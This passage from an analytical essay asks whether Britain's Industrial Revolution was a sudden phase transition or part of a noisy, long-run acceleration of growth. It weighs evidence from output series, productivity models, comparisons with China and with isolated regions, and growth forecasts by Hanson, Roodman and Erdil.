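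Christiano acknowledged that some of this growth was recovery from the plague, but thought it was fast even from peak to peak. The fitted lines give about 0.3% a year from 1348 to 1781, a doubling time of around 225 years. That is well above the world average for the Middle Ages, but much less surprising than 0.6%.

The average growth rates of total output over the two long periods also fit the superexponential formula surprisingly well. Output grew about 9.7-fold from the middle of the 1477–1781 line to the middle of the 1782–1913 line. With Roodman's preferred scale effect of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen 3.5-fold, and it rose 3.4-fold. The averages alone are therefore consistent with either a jump or a steady climb in the growth rate. Evidence for a jump has to come from growth within each period, where the formula predicts a steady rise.

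Crafts and Mills also tried a version in which the growth rate could change smoothly after 1781, and it fits better. Its coefficients imply that growth jumped from 0.6% to about 1.4% in 1781, rose to a peak of 2.3% in 1857 and then fell to about 1.7% by 1913. The estimates still include a jump even though growth can vary afterwards, but only because the model holds growth constant until 1781. If growth had been rising gradually since 1750, a model of this kind would show a jump too. The decline after 1857 doesn't fit either account well, although it is easier to reconcile with a regime in which growth is typically about 2% than with a process that should keep accelerating.

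Another weakness is that Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye. They started with dates from the Broadberry team's description of the period, tried others nearby and kept those that fitted best. They call the result a descriptive device. The narrow ranges around their estimates, such as 0.56% to 0.64% for the years up to 1781, are calculated as if the dates and the straight-line trends were known. If a flexible smoothed trend replaces the straight lines, the standard error on the growth rate in any one year is about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference in trend growth between periods is statistically significant.

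Crafts and Mills's model fits awkwardly with the noisy-acceleration account because its ordinary shocks fade quickly. Less than a tenth of a shock to output per person remains after ten years, whereas shocks in Roodman's model last and also change later growth. But the quick fading depends on accepting the breaks. When Crafts and Mills left out the breaks of 1707 and 1822, their test could no longer rule out permanent shocks after 1663 (p = 0.92). Perron found the same problem in American data, where ignoring breaks could make temporary shocks look permanent. Because the break dates were chosen with hindsight, it is harder to know whether the British shocks were temporary or permanent.

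### Erdil's concession

Before this exchange, a graph of British output per person had helped convince Erdil that something discontinuous happened. It bends sharply upwards in the mid-seventeenth century, near the date he gave for the start of the transition. He then saw no such bend in the graph of total output, and suspected that the English Civil War of 1642–1651 had disturbed what would otherwise have been a smoother trend. He conceded that the plots were evidence against the phase-transition model and for a smoother one, such as a hyperbolic model.

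In the Broadberry accounts, total output grew by 0.78% a year between the 1650s and 1700, slightly slower than in the second half of the sixteenth century, so it shows no upward bend. Output per person rose fast only because population had stopped growing. The break that Crafts and Mills date to 1663 is therefore largely a break in population, and Erdil was right to stop relying on it.

Erdil conceded more than the figures required, though. Total output does bend visibly, a century later than the bend he gave up, and its growth rate roughly doubled in the half-century around that point. Growth had not drifted upward over the previous three centuries, unless one subtracts the recovery from the plague. Erdil could have moved the transition to between about 1750 and 1830. It would then have taken less time than output needed to double at the old 0.6% rate, as his definition requires. He would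 still have had the harder task of explaining why England was already growing so steadily beforehand.

### Removing the effect of population

When a plague kills half the workers, the survivors have twice as much land each, and they earn more although nobody has invented anything. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate this effect from productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital. In the simplest version of their model,

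log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, before and after the Black Death, gives an estimate of 0.7. With that value, halving the population should raise wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same, and any rise beyond that is productivity growth.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose a lot. Then population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This could not have happened if productivity had grown over those three centuries. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together.

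To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues let productivity growth shift twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. In the simple version, the most likely date for the first shift is 1600, with a 60% chance that it came before 1640 and 73% before 1680. Fuller versions, which also model population growth, favour 1600 more strongly. The table gives the estimated growth of productivity per decade:

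| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the last row, productivity would take about 350 years to double at the middle rate and 140 at the final one. Adding capital lowers the final rate from 19% to 16%, because investment explains some of the growth. The larger fall, from 16% to 5%, comes from allowing the importance of land to change after 1760, to reflect the spread of coal-fired steam engines. Energy had come mostly from food, fodder and firewood, all of which need land. In England and Wales, coal supplied 84 petajoules of energy in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, when all other sources supplied only 146. Land rents rose only modestly while population and capital grew very fast, which implies that land was holding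 production back less. The estimated share of land in production fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

Much of the speed-up after 1800 therefore came from escaping the limits of land, as in Hansen and Prescott's theory, in which production moves from farms to factories. This gives some support for a real change of regime. Slightly different assumptions about how many days people worked raise the last two rates to 3% and 6% but don't change the date. In the 2025 journal version by Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity growth again starts in 1600.

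The dates also fit Erdil's original dating of the British transition, from the early seventeenth century to about 1815. But the model can only produce steps. It allows three growth rates and fixes one of the two changes in advance, so it would estimate steps even if productivity had accelerated smoothly from 1550 onwards. The margins of error are also wide enough to allow a more gradual acceleration. Growth could be from −1% to 1% per decade before 1600, and from 1% to 4% after 1600. Kremer's theory implies about 0.4% per decade for 1200 to 1500, which is inside the first range.

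Kremer's theory has more trouble explaining why English productivity grew at different rates at two times when the population was similar. England had about 4.7 million people in the early fourteenth century and 5.2 million in 1700. If more people simply meant more ideas, productivity should have grown at much the same rate around both dates, but it was flat around the first and grew by 2% a decade around the second. A defender can reply that English inventors drew on ideas from the whole of Europe, and that printing helped spread those ideas after 1450. This is reasonable, but it means that population alone did not determine how fast productivity grew.

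The model also weakens one common argument for an early break, that English incomes had risen above subsistence before industry arrived. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded very slowly to income. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so wages could stay high for centuries before population growth brought them down. With land as important as it was before 1760, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double real wages. A farming economy could thus have a long period of high incomes without industrializing, as ancient Rome and Song China seem to have had.

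### A sudden or a gradual revolution

Historians had argued about the speed of the Industrial Revolution long before these data existed. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that growth accelerated from the 1780s and reached about 3% a year in total output and 4% in industry by the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut these rates sharply, and *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992) restated the case for the lower rates against critics. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, claims that the gradualists won the debate two decades ago.

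The revision implies that more of Britain's growth happened earlier. If we know output in 1830, and growth over the previous 50 years was 2% a year instead of 3%, output in 1780 must have been over 60% higher than we thought, so Britain must have grown more before then. This makes the acceleration longer and gentler, which fits Christiano's view better.

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, thought the new estimates too fragile to support this. Crafts weighted the sectors of the economy using occupational tables whose compiler had warned that the error for large groups could reach 60%. The tables came mainly from burial records, which rarely gave the occupations of women and children, a growing part of the factory workforce. The sample of industries left out engineering, chemicals and food processing. Crafts's figures for coal output from 1750 to 1815 were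 14% to 24% lower than another historian's.

They also made a more basic objection, that Crafts might have failed to find the Industrial Revolution because he looked for it in the growth rate of national output. New machines, child labour and the crowding of industry into a few regions could transform a society before they noticeably changed national output. If so, Erdil can reasonably base his case on births, cities and politics, as he did. But the two accounts make predictions about growth rates, so a transformation that leaves growth unchanged does not help to choose between them.

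The later accounts agree more with Crafts and Harley than with Deane and Cole. According to Broadberry, however, the team used the Crafts–Harley index for industrial output after 1700 and added some new series, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Records of people's occupations offer a separate check. *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* (Shaw-Taylor, 2026) summarises a project that reconstructs men's occupations from poll taxes, wills, baptism registers and censuses. The project draws on more than 160 million records, according to the University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’*. The researchers correct for the overrepresentation of the rich in wills. Women's occupations are missing before 1851.

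The share of men working in manufacturing and construction about doubled between 1381 and 1600. It rose throughout the seventeenth century and hardly changed over the next two, so workers had almost finished moving into industry two generations before the Industrial Revolution started. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, workers who left farming mostly moved into services. Shaw-Taylor calls the seventeenth-century phase labour-intensive industrialisation, in which making more cloth took more weavers. After the middle of the eighteenth century, machines raised output per worker, so industry could grow rapidly without taking a larger share of the workforce.

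This seems to favour a long build-up, since a century and a half of industrialisation came before the famous inventions, but the same data also imply a sharper change in technology later. In the Broadberry accounts, industry's share of the labour force rose from 36% in 1801 to 46% in 1841. If the share hardly rose, industry needed fewer additional workers for the same growth in output, so output per worker grew faster. Shaw-Taylor concludes that labour productivity in manufacturing grew twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as Crafts or the Broadberry team estimated. This revision reassigns workers between sectors without changing total output, but it counts against the idea that innovation was confined to cotton and a few other trades.

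### Two centuries of modern growth

The argument about the years since 1800 depends on how steady growth has been in the leading economy. The figures Christiano gave Erdil for British output per person imply growth of about 0.8% a year in the nineteenth century and 1.6% in the twentieth. In Roodman's figures, American income has grown steadily at 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling every 41 years.

The American line is the best evidence for a regime with a constant growth rate, but Christiano doubted that it described the frontier in the nineteenth century, when Americans were still catching up with Britain and spreading into new territory. Broadberry dates the American lead in income per person to the beginning of the twentieth century. A record of the leading economy should therefore use Britain until about 1900 and the United States after. Growth in this combined record sped up once, from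 about 0.8–1% a year in the nineteenth century to about 1.7% in the twentieth, and has not clearly sped up since.

The doubling of Britain's own growth rate, from 0.8% to 1.6%, is also not clear evidence of acceleration at the frontier. Once other countries had overtaken it, Britain could borrow their methods, and Broadberry attributes some of its growth after 1980 to this borrowing.

Growth in total output, which the superexponential formula describes, looks steadier than growth in income per person. Britain's total output grew by an average of 2.04% a year from 1782 to 1913. In the twentieth century it again grew at about 2% a year, with population growing at roughly 0.4% and income per person at 1.6%. Growth in income per person sped up as population growth slowed. At 2% a year, output grows more than sevenfold in a century, so with a scale effect of 0.55 its growth rate should have roughly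 tripled. The rate stayed at about 2%, as expected within a single growth regime.

The United States departs even further from the formula. If income per person grew at 1.7% throughout, the long fall in American population growth cut growth in total output from about 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s. Christiano answers that such models ignore low birth rates, which are crucial to explaining the gap. In Kremer's theory, a slowdown in population growth should eventually slow everything else. This is a sensible defence, but it means the post-1800 record cannot count as evidence for acceleration. It also does not explain why growth per person stayed so steady while population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate.

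Christiano accepted that a hyperbolic model without persistent shocks would have overpredicted growth year after year during the slowdown since 1960, whereas long periods without acceleration are normal in a model with growth regimes. Erdil was less sure that growth had slowed. He gave a 20% chance that it had not slowed at all, because the goods people buy have changed so much that statisticians may have mismeasured inflation.

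Britain's latest slump is harder to explain as a measurement problem. Broadberry reports that after 2007 growth in output per hour worked fell to almost zero, while productivity adjusted for capital and skills declined. A slump lasting a decade or so in one country is too short to mark a new regime and too local to tell us much about the frontier. In a noisy model, it would be a shock whose importance depends on how long it lasts.

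## Why the takeoff began in one region

The British accounts can show when growth accelerated, but explaining why this happened in Britain requires a comparison with other places. In 1700 England had about 5 million people and China about 160 million. If more people simply produced more ideas, as Kremer (1993) assumed, China would have been the more likely place for an industrial revolution.

Garfinkel counts the takeoff's start in one region as evidence for the phase-transition account. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he points out that Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while Chinese technology hardly advanced over the same years. We would expect this pattern if one economy got past some barrier to growth and others then copied it.

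Differences between countries today support the same conclusion. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, although the two countries are alike in many other ways. Garfinkel infers that bad institutions can hold growth far below what an economy's size would allow. He suggests that every country before the Industrial Revolution faced similar barriers, such as having to get nearly all its energy from plants and having no richer country to copy. The economist Daron Acemoglu writes in a growth textbook that theories based on scale describe the world as a whole and can't explain when or where growth began.

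Institutional differences between regions are weaker evidence for a phase transition than they seem, because the noisy-acceleration account treats institutions as part of the noise. If barriers rise and fall at random in different places, some region will be first, and it need not be the largest. Kremer acknowledged this when he wrote that, between countries and over short periods, inventiveness per person often varies more than population does. The evidence would favour a phase transition only if the barriers had held everywhere until about the eighteenth century and then fallen permanently.

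### What Mokyr and Allen think changed

Mokyr thinks that economies before the Industrial Revolution grew mainly through trade, better markets and better use of existing resources, and that important inventions added little to growth. Afterwards, in his view, growth came mainly from what he calls "useful knowledge", both scientific and practical.

*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) reports that between 9% and 12% of teenage boys in eighteenth-century England started a fee-paying apprenticeship, and that the number of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century onwards. The paper cites the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who argues that Chinese inventors learned from experience and never moved on to systematic experiment. A large population is a great advantage when people find improvements by accident in the course of their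 work. People who experiment deliberately can each try far more ideas, so a small country with a few of them can overtake a large one. If Lin is right, the relationship between population and ideas changed, which would be a phase transition in the full sense.

In Allen's explanation, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade networks brought England an economic boom, especially in textiles, and pushed wages unusually high. High wages made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Other places had paid high wages at other times, but England also had huge reserves of accessible coal, so it was cheap to replace workers with machines that burned fuel. Jobs in manufacturing and trade also encouraged people to learn to read and count. In the nineteenth century these conditions supported steam power and organised research. Growth then sustained itself, because labour-saving machines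 raised productivity and wages, and higher wages made further machines worth inventing.

This explains why even a large country with cheap labour could miss out. But the account starts with a boom that owed little to new technology, and it places the tipping point only in the nineteenth century. Garfinkel accepts that coal hardly mattered for overall growth before then. Christiano replied that if the earlier conditions had already produced a great acceleration, that acceleration was mostly what he wanted to explain and forecast.

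Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, transport speed, education, financial and political institutions, and organised research. Christiano thought a longer list made a sudden break less likely, since seven causes that vary independently will rarely change together. Garfinkel answered that they did seem to change within the same few centuries, and that explanations like Allen's connect several of them, though he found none fully satisfying.

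Garfinkel's appeal to the opinion of economic historians may not be very secure either. In 1993, Kremer found it ironic that growth theorists were building models with sharp breaks while many economic historians stressed continuity.

### Whether China would have followed

Christiano replied mainly that, seen from far enough away, "1200 AD is just yesterday from 1700AD". He considered random fluctuations lasting 500 years normal, so he thought Britain's lead of a century or two needed no special explanation. He also gave China a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years and, failing that, a reasonable chance in the next 500.

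At first he went further, and thought China would probably have industrialised soon after Europe. He based this on population, which grew very fast in both places. Kremer's appendix gives these figures:

| Year | Europe (millions) | Growth per year over the next century | China (millions) | Growth per year over the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 36 | 0.20% | 66 | 0.46% |
| 1100 | 44 | 0.28% | 105 | 0.09% |
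| 1200 | 58 | 0.31% | 115 | −0.29% |
| 1300 | 79 | −0.28% | 86 | −0.06% |
| 1400 | 60 | 0.30% | 81 | 0.31% |
| 1500 | 81 | 0.21% | 110 | 0.37% |
| 1600 | 100 | 0.18% | 160 | 0% |
| 1700 | 120 | 0.41% | 160 | 0.72% |
| 1800 | 180 | | 330 | |

China's population grew faster than Europe's in the eleventh, sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. In 1800, these figures alone would have given no reason to expect Europe to pull ahead.

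Garfinkel attributed much of China's eighteenth-century surge to an accident of ecology. Maize and potatoes, brought from the Americas, grew on land too poor for rice and wheat, so farmers could cultivate much more of the country. Markets also expanded, but there was little sign of new technology. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Historians commonly think China was entering a decline by the early nineteenth century, partly because its large population was straining damaged land. Christiano agreed that the fast growth sounded like a blip, but he kept his estimate of 500 years.

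Nobody can check that estimate, because events in China were no longer independent of Britain after British industry and warships arrived in the nineteenth century. If chance can move a region's takeoff by 500 years in either direction, Britain being first is not evidence for or against noisy acceleration.

Two other commenters on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* disagreed about whether historians and growth theorists are in conflict. One argued that if growth had always been accelerating, historians would have little to explain about the Industrial Revolution, yet they see it as a contingent event that several advanced societies never came close to. The other thought that both could be right, with the theorists describing the trend and the historians explaining one large piece of noise. The timing of electricity and computers also depended on chance, but growth in the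 leading economies stayed nearly constant while inventors developed them. Garfinkel sympathised with the first commenter but agreed that the answer depends on how much noise one allows. He also thought that if the Americas had not existed, the takeoff might well have come much later, which no model based on population would predict.

### When Europe and China drew apart

When incomes diverged also matters, because a long lead before mechanization would suggest a gradual build-up. In 2000 the historian Kenneth Pomeranz called the income gap that opened between Europe and Asia the Great Divergence. He claimed that as late as 1800 the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands.

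Broadberry and Zhai date the divergence to around 1700. In the eleventh century, under the Northern Song dynasty, the region around the Chinese capital Kaifeng was probably the richest in the world, and British income per person was less than half as high. Britain overtook the Yangzi Delta only at the end of the seventeenth century. By then British incomes were rising, while those in the Delta had begun a long decline.

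They then ask how much of this came from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour, education, capital and land does not account for. In Britain, its growth per year was:

| Period | Productivity growth | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1340s–1400s | 0.25% | −0.73% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.35% | −0.21% |
| 1450s–1640s | −0.19% | 0.50% |
| 1640s–1690s | 0.49% | 0.84% |
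| 1690s–1830s | 0.31% | 1.08% |
| 1830s–1860s | 0.36% | 2.28% |

British productivity growth turned positive in the 1640s and stayed between 0.3% and 0.5% for more than two centuries. This looks like a regime that began well before the famous machines, close to the 1600 date that Bouscasse and colleagues found by a different method. In China, productivity grew under the Northern Song but mostly fell between 1400 and the 1840s, except for a few decades in the seventeenth century when war had killed about a quarter of the population. These estimates are residuals, so they include any errors in the other series. They also count gains from new trade routes and from workers leaving farming as productivity growth, so they can't be used to separate the effect of Mokyr's useful knowledge from that of better markets.

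The Chinese data are much weaker than the British data. Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found that the standard series attributed over 35% of output in the early Ming dynasty, around 1400, to the government, while European governments in peacetime rarely spent more than 10%. Correcting this lowers estimated Chinese incomes in the early Ming by about a quarter and puts the Yangzi Delta 20% to 40% below the leading European country for most of that dynasty. Solar also doubts that Chinese incomes peaked around 1700, because the apparent peak may come from an underestimate of the population. Without the peak, the divergence could have begun gradually in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Broadberry and Zhai use a corrected national series and a separate estimate for the Delta from local records, and still date the divergence to 1700.

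Both dates concern income per person, but total output followed a different path. Solar's corrected figures put Chinese income per person at $874 in 1700 and $576 in 1800. Multiplied by the populations in Kremer's appendix, they imply that total output grew by about 0.3% a year. If China had only 138 million people in 1700, the figure used in the standard income series, the rate was about 0.45%, close to Britain's rate before 1750. So total output, the variable that the superexponential formula describes, grew in eighteenth-century China even though income per person fell.

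### Surges that faded

Many earlier economies grew fast for a while and then stopped. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History*, called these spurts "efflorescences", periods when population, living standards, cities and technology all advance together. His examples include classical Athens, Rome in the second century, Song China, Baghdad under the caliphs, medieval Europe, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Golden Age. If growth shocks persist for centuries, as Christiano supposes, these spurts should have lasted a long time.

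*Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone 2021) finds that earlier episodes of growth lasted only a few decades. The best-measured case is Holland, where income per person rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s while population grew by 37%. Total output quadrupled between 1540 and 1640, then stopped growing. In the first years of the 1800s it was within 5% of its level 160 years earlier. Song China seems similar. Garfinkel remembered its population doubling between 1000 and 1200, although Kremer's figures show a rise of about 75%. Nearly all of that rise came before 1100, and population fell between 1200 and 1300.

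Goldstone thinks England between 1650 and 1700 was another case of growth that slowed. Light woollen cloths sold well abroad and industrial output per head rose by 73%, but it rose by only 8.6% in the next half-century. In his view, no society before 1800 had an income per person much above $1,800 a year, in 1990 dollars, and sustained growth came suddenly afterwards, which would be a late phase transition.

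In *Dating the Great Divergence*, a reply to Goldstone, Broadberry (2020) objects that Goldstone combines two different patterns. In Italy and Spain, income gains disappeared when growth reversed, so income had no upward trend between 1300 and 1800. In Britain and Holland, income stayed at its new level until the next surge. Goldstone holds that societies usually kept their gains for generations, but if they had, average incomes would have risen through most of world history, and they did not. Broadberry's objection seems right. He also points out that slower British growth in the eighteenth century, which Goldstone argues for, would make the divergence earlier, not later. The income series are tied together at 1840, so slower growth up to that date means Britain was already richer in 1700.

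The surges also help estimate how persistent shocks are. Fast growth in one region usually seems to have lasted a century or less, while stagnation could last much longer. By 1700 China had gone almost 600 years without a long period of productivity growth. Anyone who thinks China would have recovered within another 500 years is assuming the next lull would have been shorter than the last.

How lucky Britain would have had to be depends on whether we measure a surge in years or, as Christiano does, in doublings of output. If a regional surge has an even chance of ending in each century, it has a 9% chance of lasting 350 years, as Britain's has since 1650. Among eight surges, Goldstone's seven and Britain's, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 50%. British output had doubled seven or eight times by 2000. If a surge instead has an even chance of ending at each doubling, the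 chance that at least one of the eight lasts through that many doublings is only about 4%.

A defender of noisy acceleration can answer that Britain did not need luck for 350 years, because the growth rate that a region falls back to was rising as the world economy grew. The list of surges is also biased towards short ones, because if a surge had never ended, historians would have called it an industrial revolution.

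### Regions that the sea cut off

A better test would compare regions that developed separately from the start, and one natural experiment allows this. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea flooded land bridges and almost ended contact among Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that these regions began with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so larger regions had more potential inventors. If ideas depend on population, larger regions should have had more advanced technology and denser populations in 1500, whereas if technology improves regardless of population, neither should be related to land area.

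The regions ranked as predicted. Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and calendars. Australia came third, where people lived by hunting and gathering, and then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island came last, where the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the first four regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

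Kremer also tried to predict population densities. From a common starting density d₀, his theory implies that after t years a region with land area T should have a density of

d = 1 ÷ (1/d₀ − k × t × T)

where k is the growth rate of population per person alive. He chose k to match the density of the Old World, and then calculated the others:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
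|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for the two smallest regions are good, but they amount to little more than predicting that density hardly changed there. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching the Old World also requires population growth of 3.35% a year for each billion people, more than six times the 0.52% that Kremer estimated from world data. With that value, density in the Old World would become infinite around 1570, so small changes in the assumptions alter the results enormously. Kremer gets closer to the American figure, predicting about 0.2, by starting with 10 million people in the world and treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region.

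The ranking is more convincing than the densities, but it rests on four or five cases. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area reflects more than the number of inventors. Kremer added Britain and Japan as partial cases, since both fell behind their neighbours after the sea cut them off. Immigrants brought farming to Britain around 4000 BCE, about 1,500 years after Britain became an island.

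The people of Tasmania also lost the ability to make bone tools. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a Discover article by Jared Diamond that Kremer cites, attributes the island's simple technology to its small population. Henrich (2004) later used a formal model of cultural evolution to explain the Tasmanian case. Kremer noted that if people can forget technology, a small enough population may stagnate or die out, though he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

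The experiment is decent evidence that population size matters when regions are isolated for 10,000 years and differ in area by a factor of ten or more. Defenders of a phase transition can accept this, since population size also matters in Galor and Weil's theory. The experiment doesn't help compare Britain with China, because both were in the same region.

### Countries that started later

After Britain, other countries began to grow quickly at different times, many of them abruptly. Japan started after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and South Korea after the Second World War. Garfinkel thinks South Korea's "growth miracle" could naturally be called a phase transition. Each case supports the idea that something can hold an economy back and then stop doing so.

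Sharp breaks in the growth of countries that started late are much weaker evidence about the leading economy, because a late starter can copy. Suppose a country has an eighth of the income per person of the frontier economy, which grows by 1.7% a year. To catch up in 50 years, it must grow by about 6% a year and then slow to 1.7%. Its growth record would contain two sharp breaks even if the frontier had never had one. The phase transition and noisy acceleration accounts both predict this, since both allow ideas to spread.

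Christiano took Europe's growth between 1000 and 1700 as a sign of acceleration, because he thought it was far faster than any earlier society could have sustained. Another commenter answered that northern Europe had been a backwater in 1000, so part of that growth was catching up with places like China. If so, the European figures overstate how fast the most advanced economies were growing in those centuries.

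Japan's history offers some support for the view that the takeoff followed a longer period of preparation. According to Broadberry, Japan's income per person rose between 1450 and 1600, held steady, and rose again in the eighteenth century, without any major reversal. This resembles the British and Dutch pattern, and Japan was the first Asian country to achieve modern growth. If avoiding reversals prepares an economy to industrialise, the conditions for the takeoff were not unique to Britain. But Japan started from a lower level, grew more slowly and kept falling behind Europe until the late nineteenth century. By the time it industrialised, it had British and other Western methods to copy, so we can't tell from its history whether or when it would have industrialised without them.

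## What each account implies for future growth

Forecasters usually expect world economic growth to slow gradually, because population growth is falling, countries that copy richer ones will run out of things to copy, and income per person in the United States has grown at only 1.7% a year since 1820. In Roodman's summary of this view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Both accounts of the industrial takeoff give reasons to doubt that forecast.

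### The next growth mode

Hanson assumed that a future transition would resemble the earlier ones, and applied their speed-ups to the present growth mode. In his preferred fit (the CES version), output in the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, and each mode is roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. He projected that output in the next mode would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that this sounds too fantastic to take seriously, but thought a similar forecast would have sounded the same before farming or industry.

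The projection depends heavily on how one counts modes. In the plain sum of exponentials, the unnamed 58-year mode splits the rise of industry into two smaller speed-ups, and the next doubling time could range from about three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of 19% a year, which is extraordinary but much easier to imagine than doubling every three weeks.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson took the economy to be doubling about every 15 years, assumed growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and concluded that it would then double every week to month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. His shorter figures seem to come from the 6.3-year doubling time, which data since 2000 don't support.

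The date is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In 2000, Hanson also counted only the doublings of a mode's own output while it was the largest mode, which gave 2067 or 2075. More recently, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he put the transition at roughly some time in the next century, with the economy doubling every month or faster within five years.

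Erdil's 2022 essay used the same two completed modes to estimate a probability. Suppose that a mode has a constant but unknown chance r of ending per doubling of output, so the chance that it lasts more than x doublings is e^(−r × x). Erdil started with a standard prior for r, proportional to 1 ÷ r, which favours no particular scale. On Hanson's figures, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5. Erdil counted about 10 so far for industry, which makes 26.4 doublings with two endings. Averaging over all values of r, weighted by how well each fits, gives

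chance that the present mode ends within x more doublings = 1 − (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + x))²

| Further doublings | Years, at 20 years per doubling | Chance that the mode has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 40 | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% |
| 11 | 220 | 50% |
| 20 | 400 | 68% |

The 14% for two doublings matches the figure in Erdil's essay. The essay's median of about 7 doublings comes from a simpler calculation that assumes a fixed 10% chance of an ending per doubling. Based on two endings in 26.4 doublings, the estimated chance would be nearer 7.6% and the median 9. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises the median to 11, because the rate could be very low.

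Miscounting the industrial doublings would matter little. With the seven and a half doublings since 1700 in Roodman's series, the chance for the next two doublings is 15%. The assumed distribution of mode lengths matters far more. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more likely and, on the same data, puts the median about 175 doublings away. He preferred the exponential distribution because the Pareto gives a large probability to amounts of growth that may be physically impossible.

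Raising the 14% to even odds would take evidence about six times as likely if a transition were coming within two doublings as if it were not. In March 2022, Erdil thought that progress in AI fell far short of this. Later progress in AI could change that judgement but not the 14%, which depends only on history.

### Projecting the accelerating curve

Roodman's fitted model gives a much earlier date. Run forward from 2019, it reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. This assumes the model is correct, and neither Christiano nor Roodman trusts it enough to accept that probability.

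The failure of an earlier projection is a reason to be careful. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the day as a joke, but the curve had fitted 2,000 years of estimates well. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and the projected date has now passed.

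The 2047 date also depends on the equation's estimate of growth in the 2010s, which is about twice the actual rate. If we keep Roodman's scale effect of 0.55 but start in 2019 with the actual rate of 3.6%, output reaches infinity around 2070. Another long period of slower growth would push the date back further.

Roodman does not expect infinite output in any year. In the equation, every improvement raises growth everywhere at once, but real inventions take time to spread. Growth could therefore become very fast without becoming infinite. The equation also leaves out natural resources, and when Roodman added them to a simulated economy, the takeoff used them up and output collapsed. People might respond to such a threat by changing how they live, which the simulation doesn't allow. Roodman takes the projection as a sign that the economy is unstable and could speed up enormously or shrink.

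### Whether the choice of account changes the forecast

Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition, but he still thinks growth will probably jump again. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argued that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, the probability of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic projection would imply. This is compatible with Erdil's 14%, since Garfinkel set no deadline.

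A series of growth modes could even lead to something like Roodman's infinity. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's next mode doubled output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Hanson thought growth would very likely reach physical limits within, at most, a few decades of a new mode starting. Even a slow new mode that doubled output every two years would last only 40 years if it ran for 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any earlier mode had.

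Christiano's own forecast from history was "maybe, maybe not", and he thought his disagreement with Garfinkel should hardly change it. He also thought that decades of slow growth had made continued stagnation more likely than the historical rate of speed-ups suggests. Karnofsky similarly argues on Cold Takes that a growth explosion this century is plausible on either account, although the case is a little weaker if growth came in separate modes.

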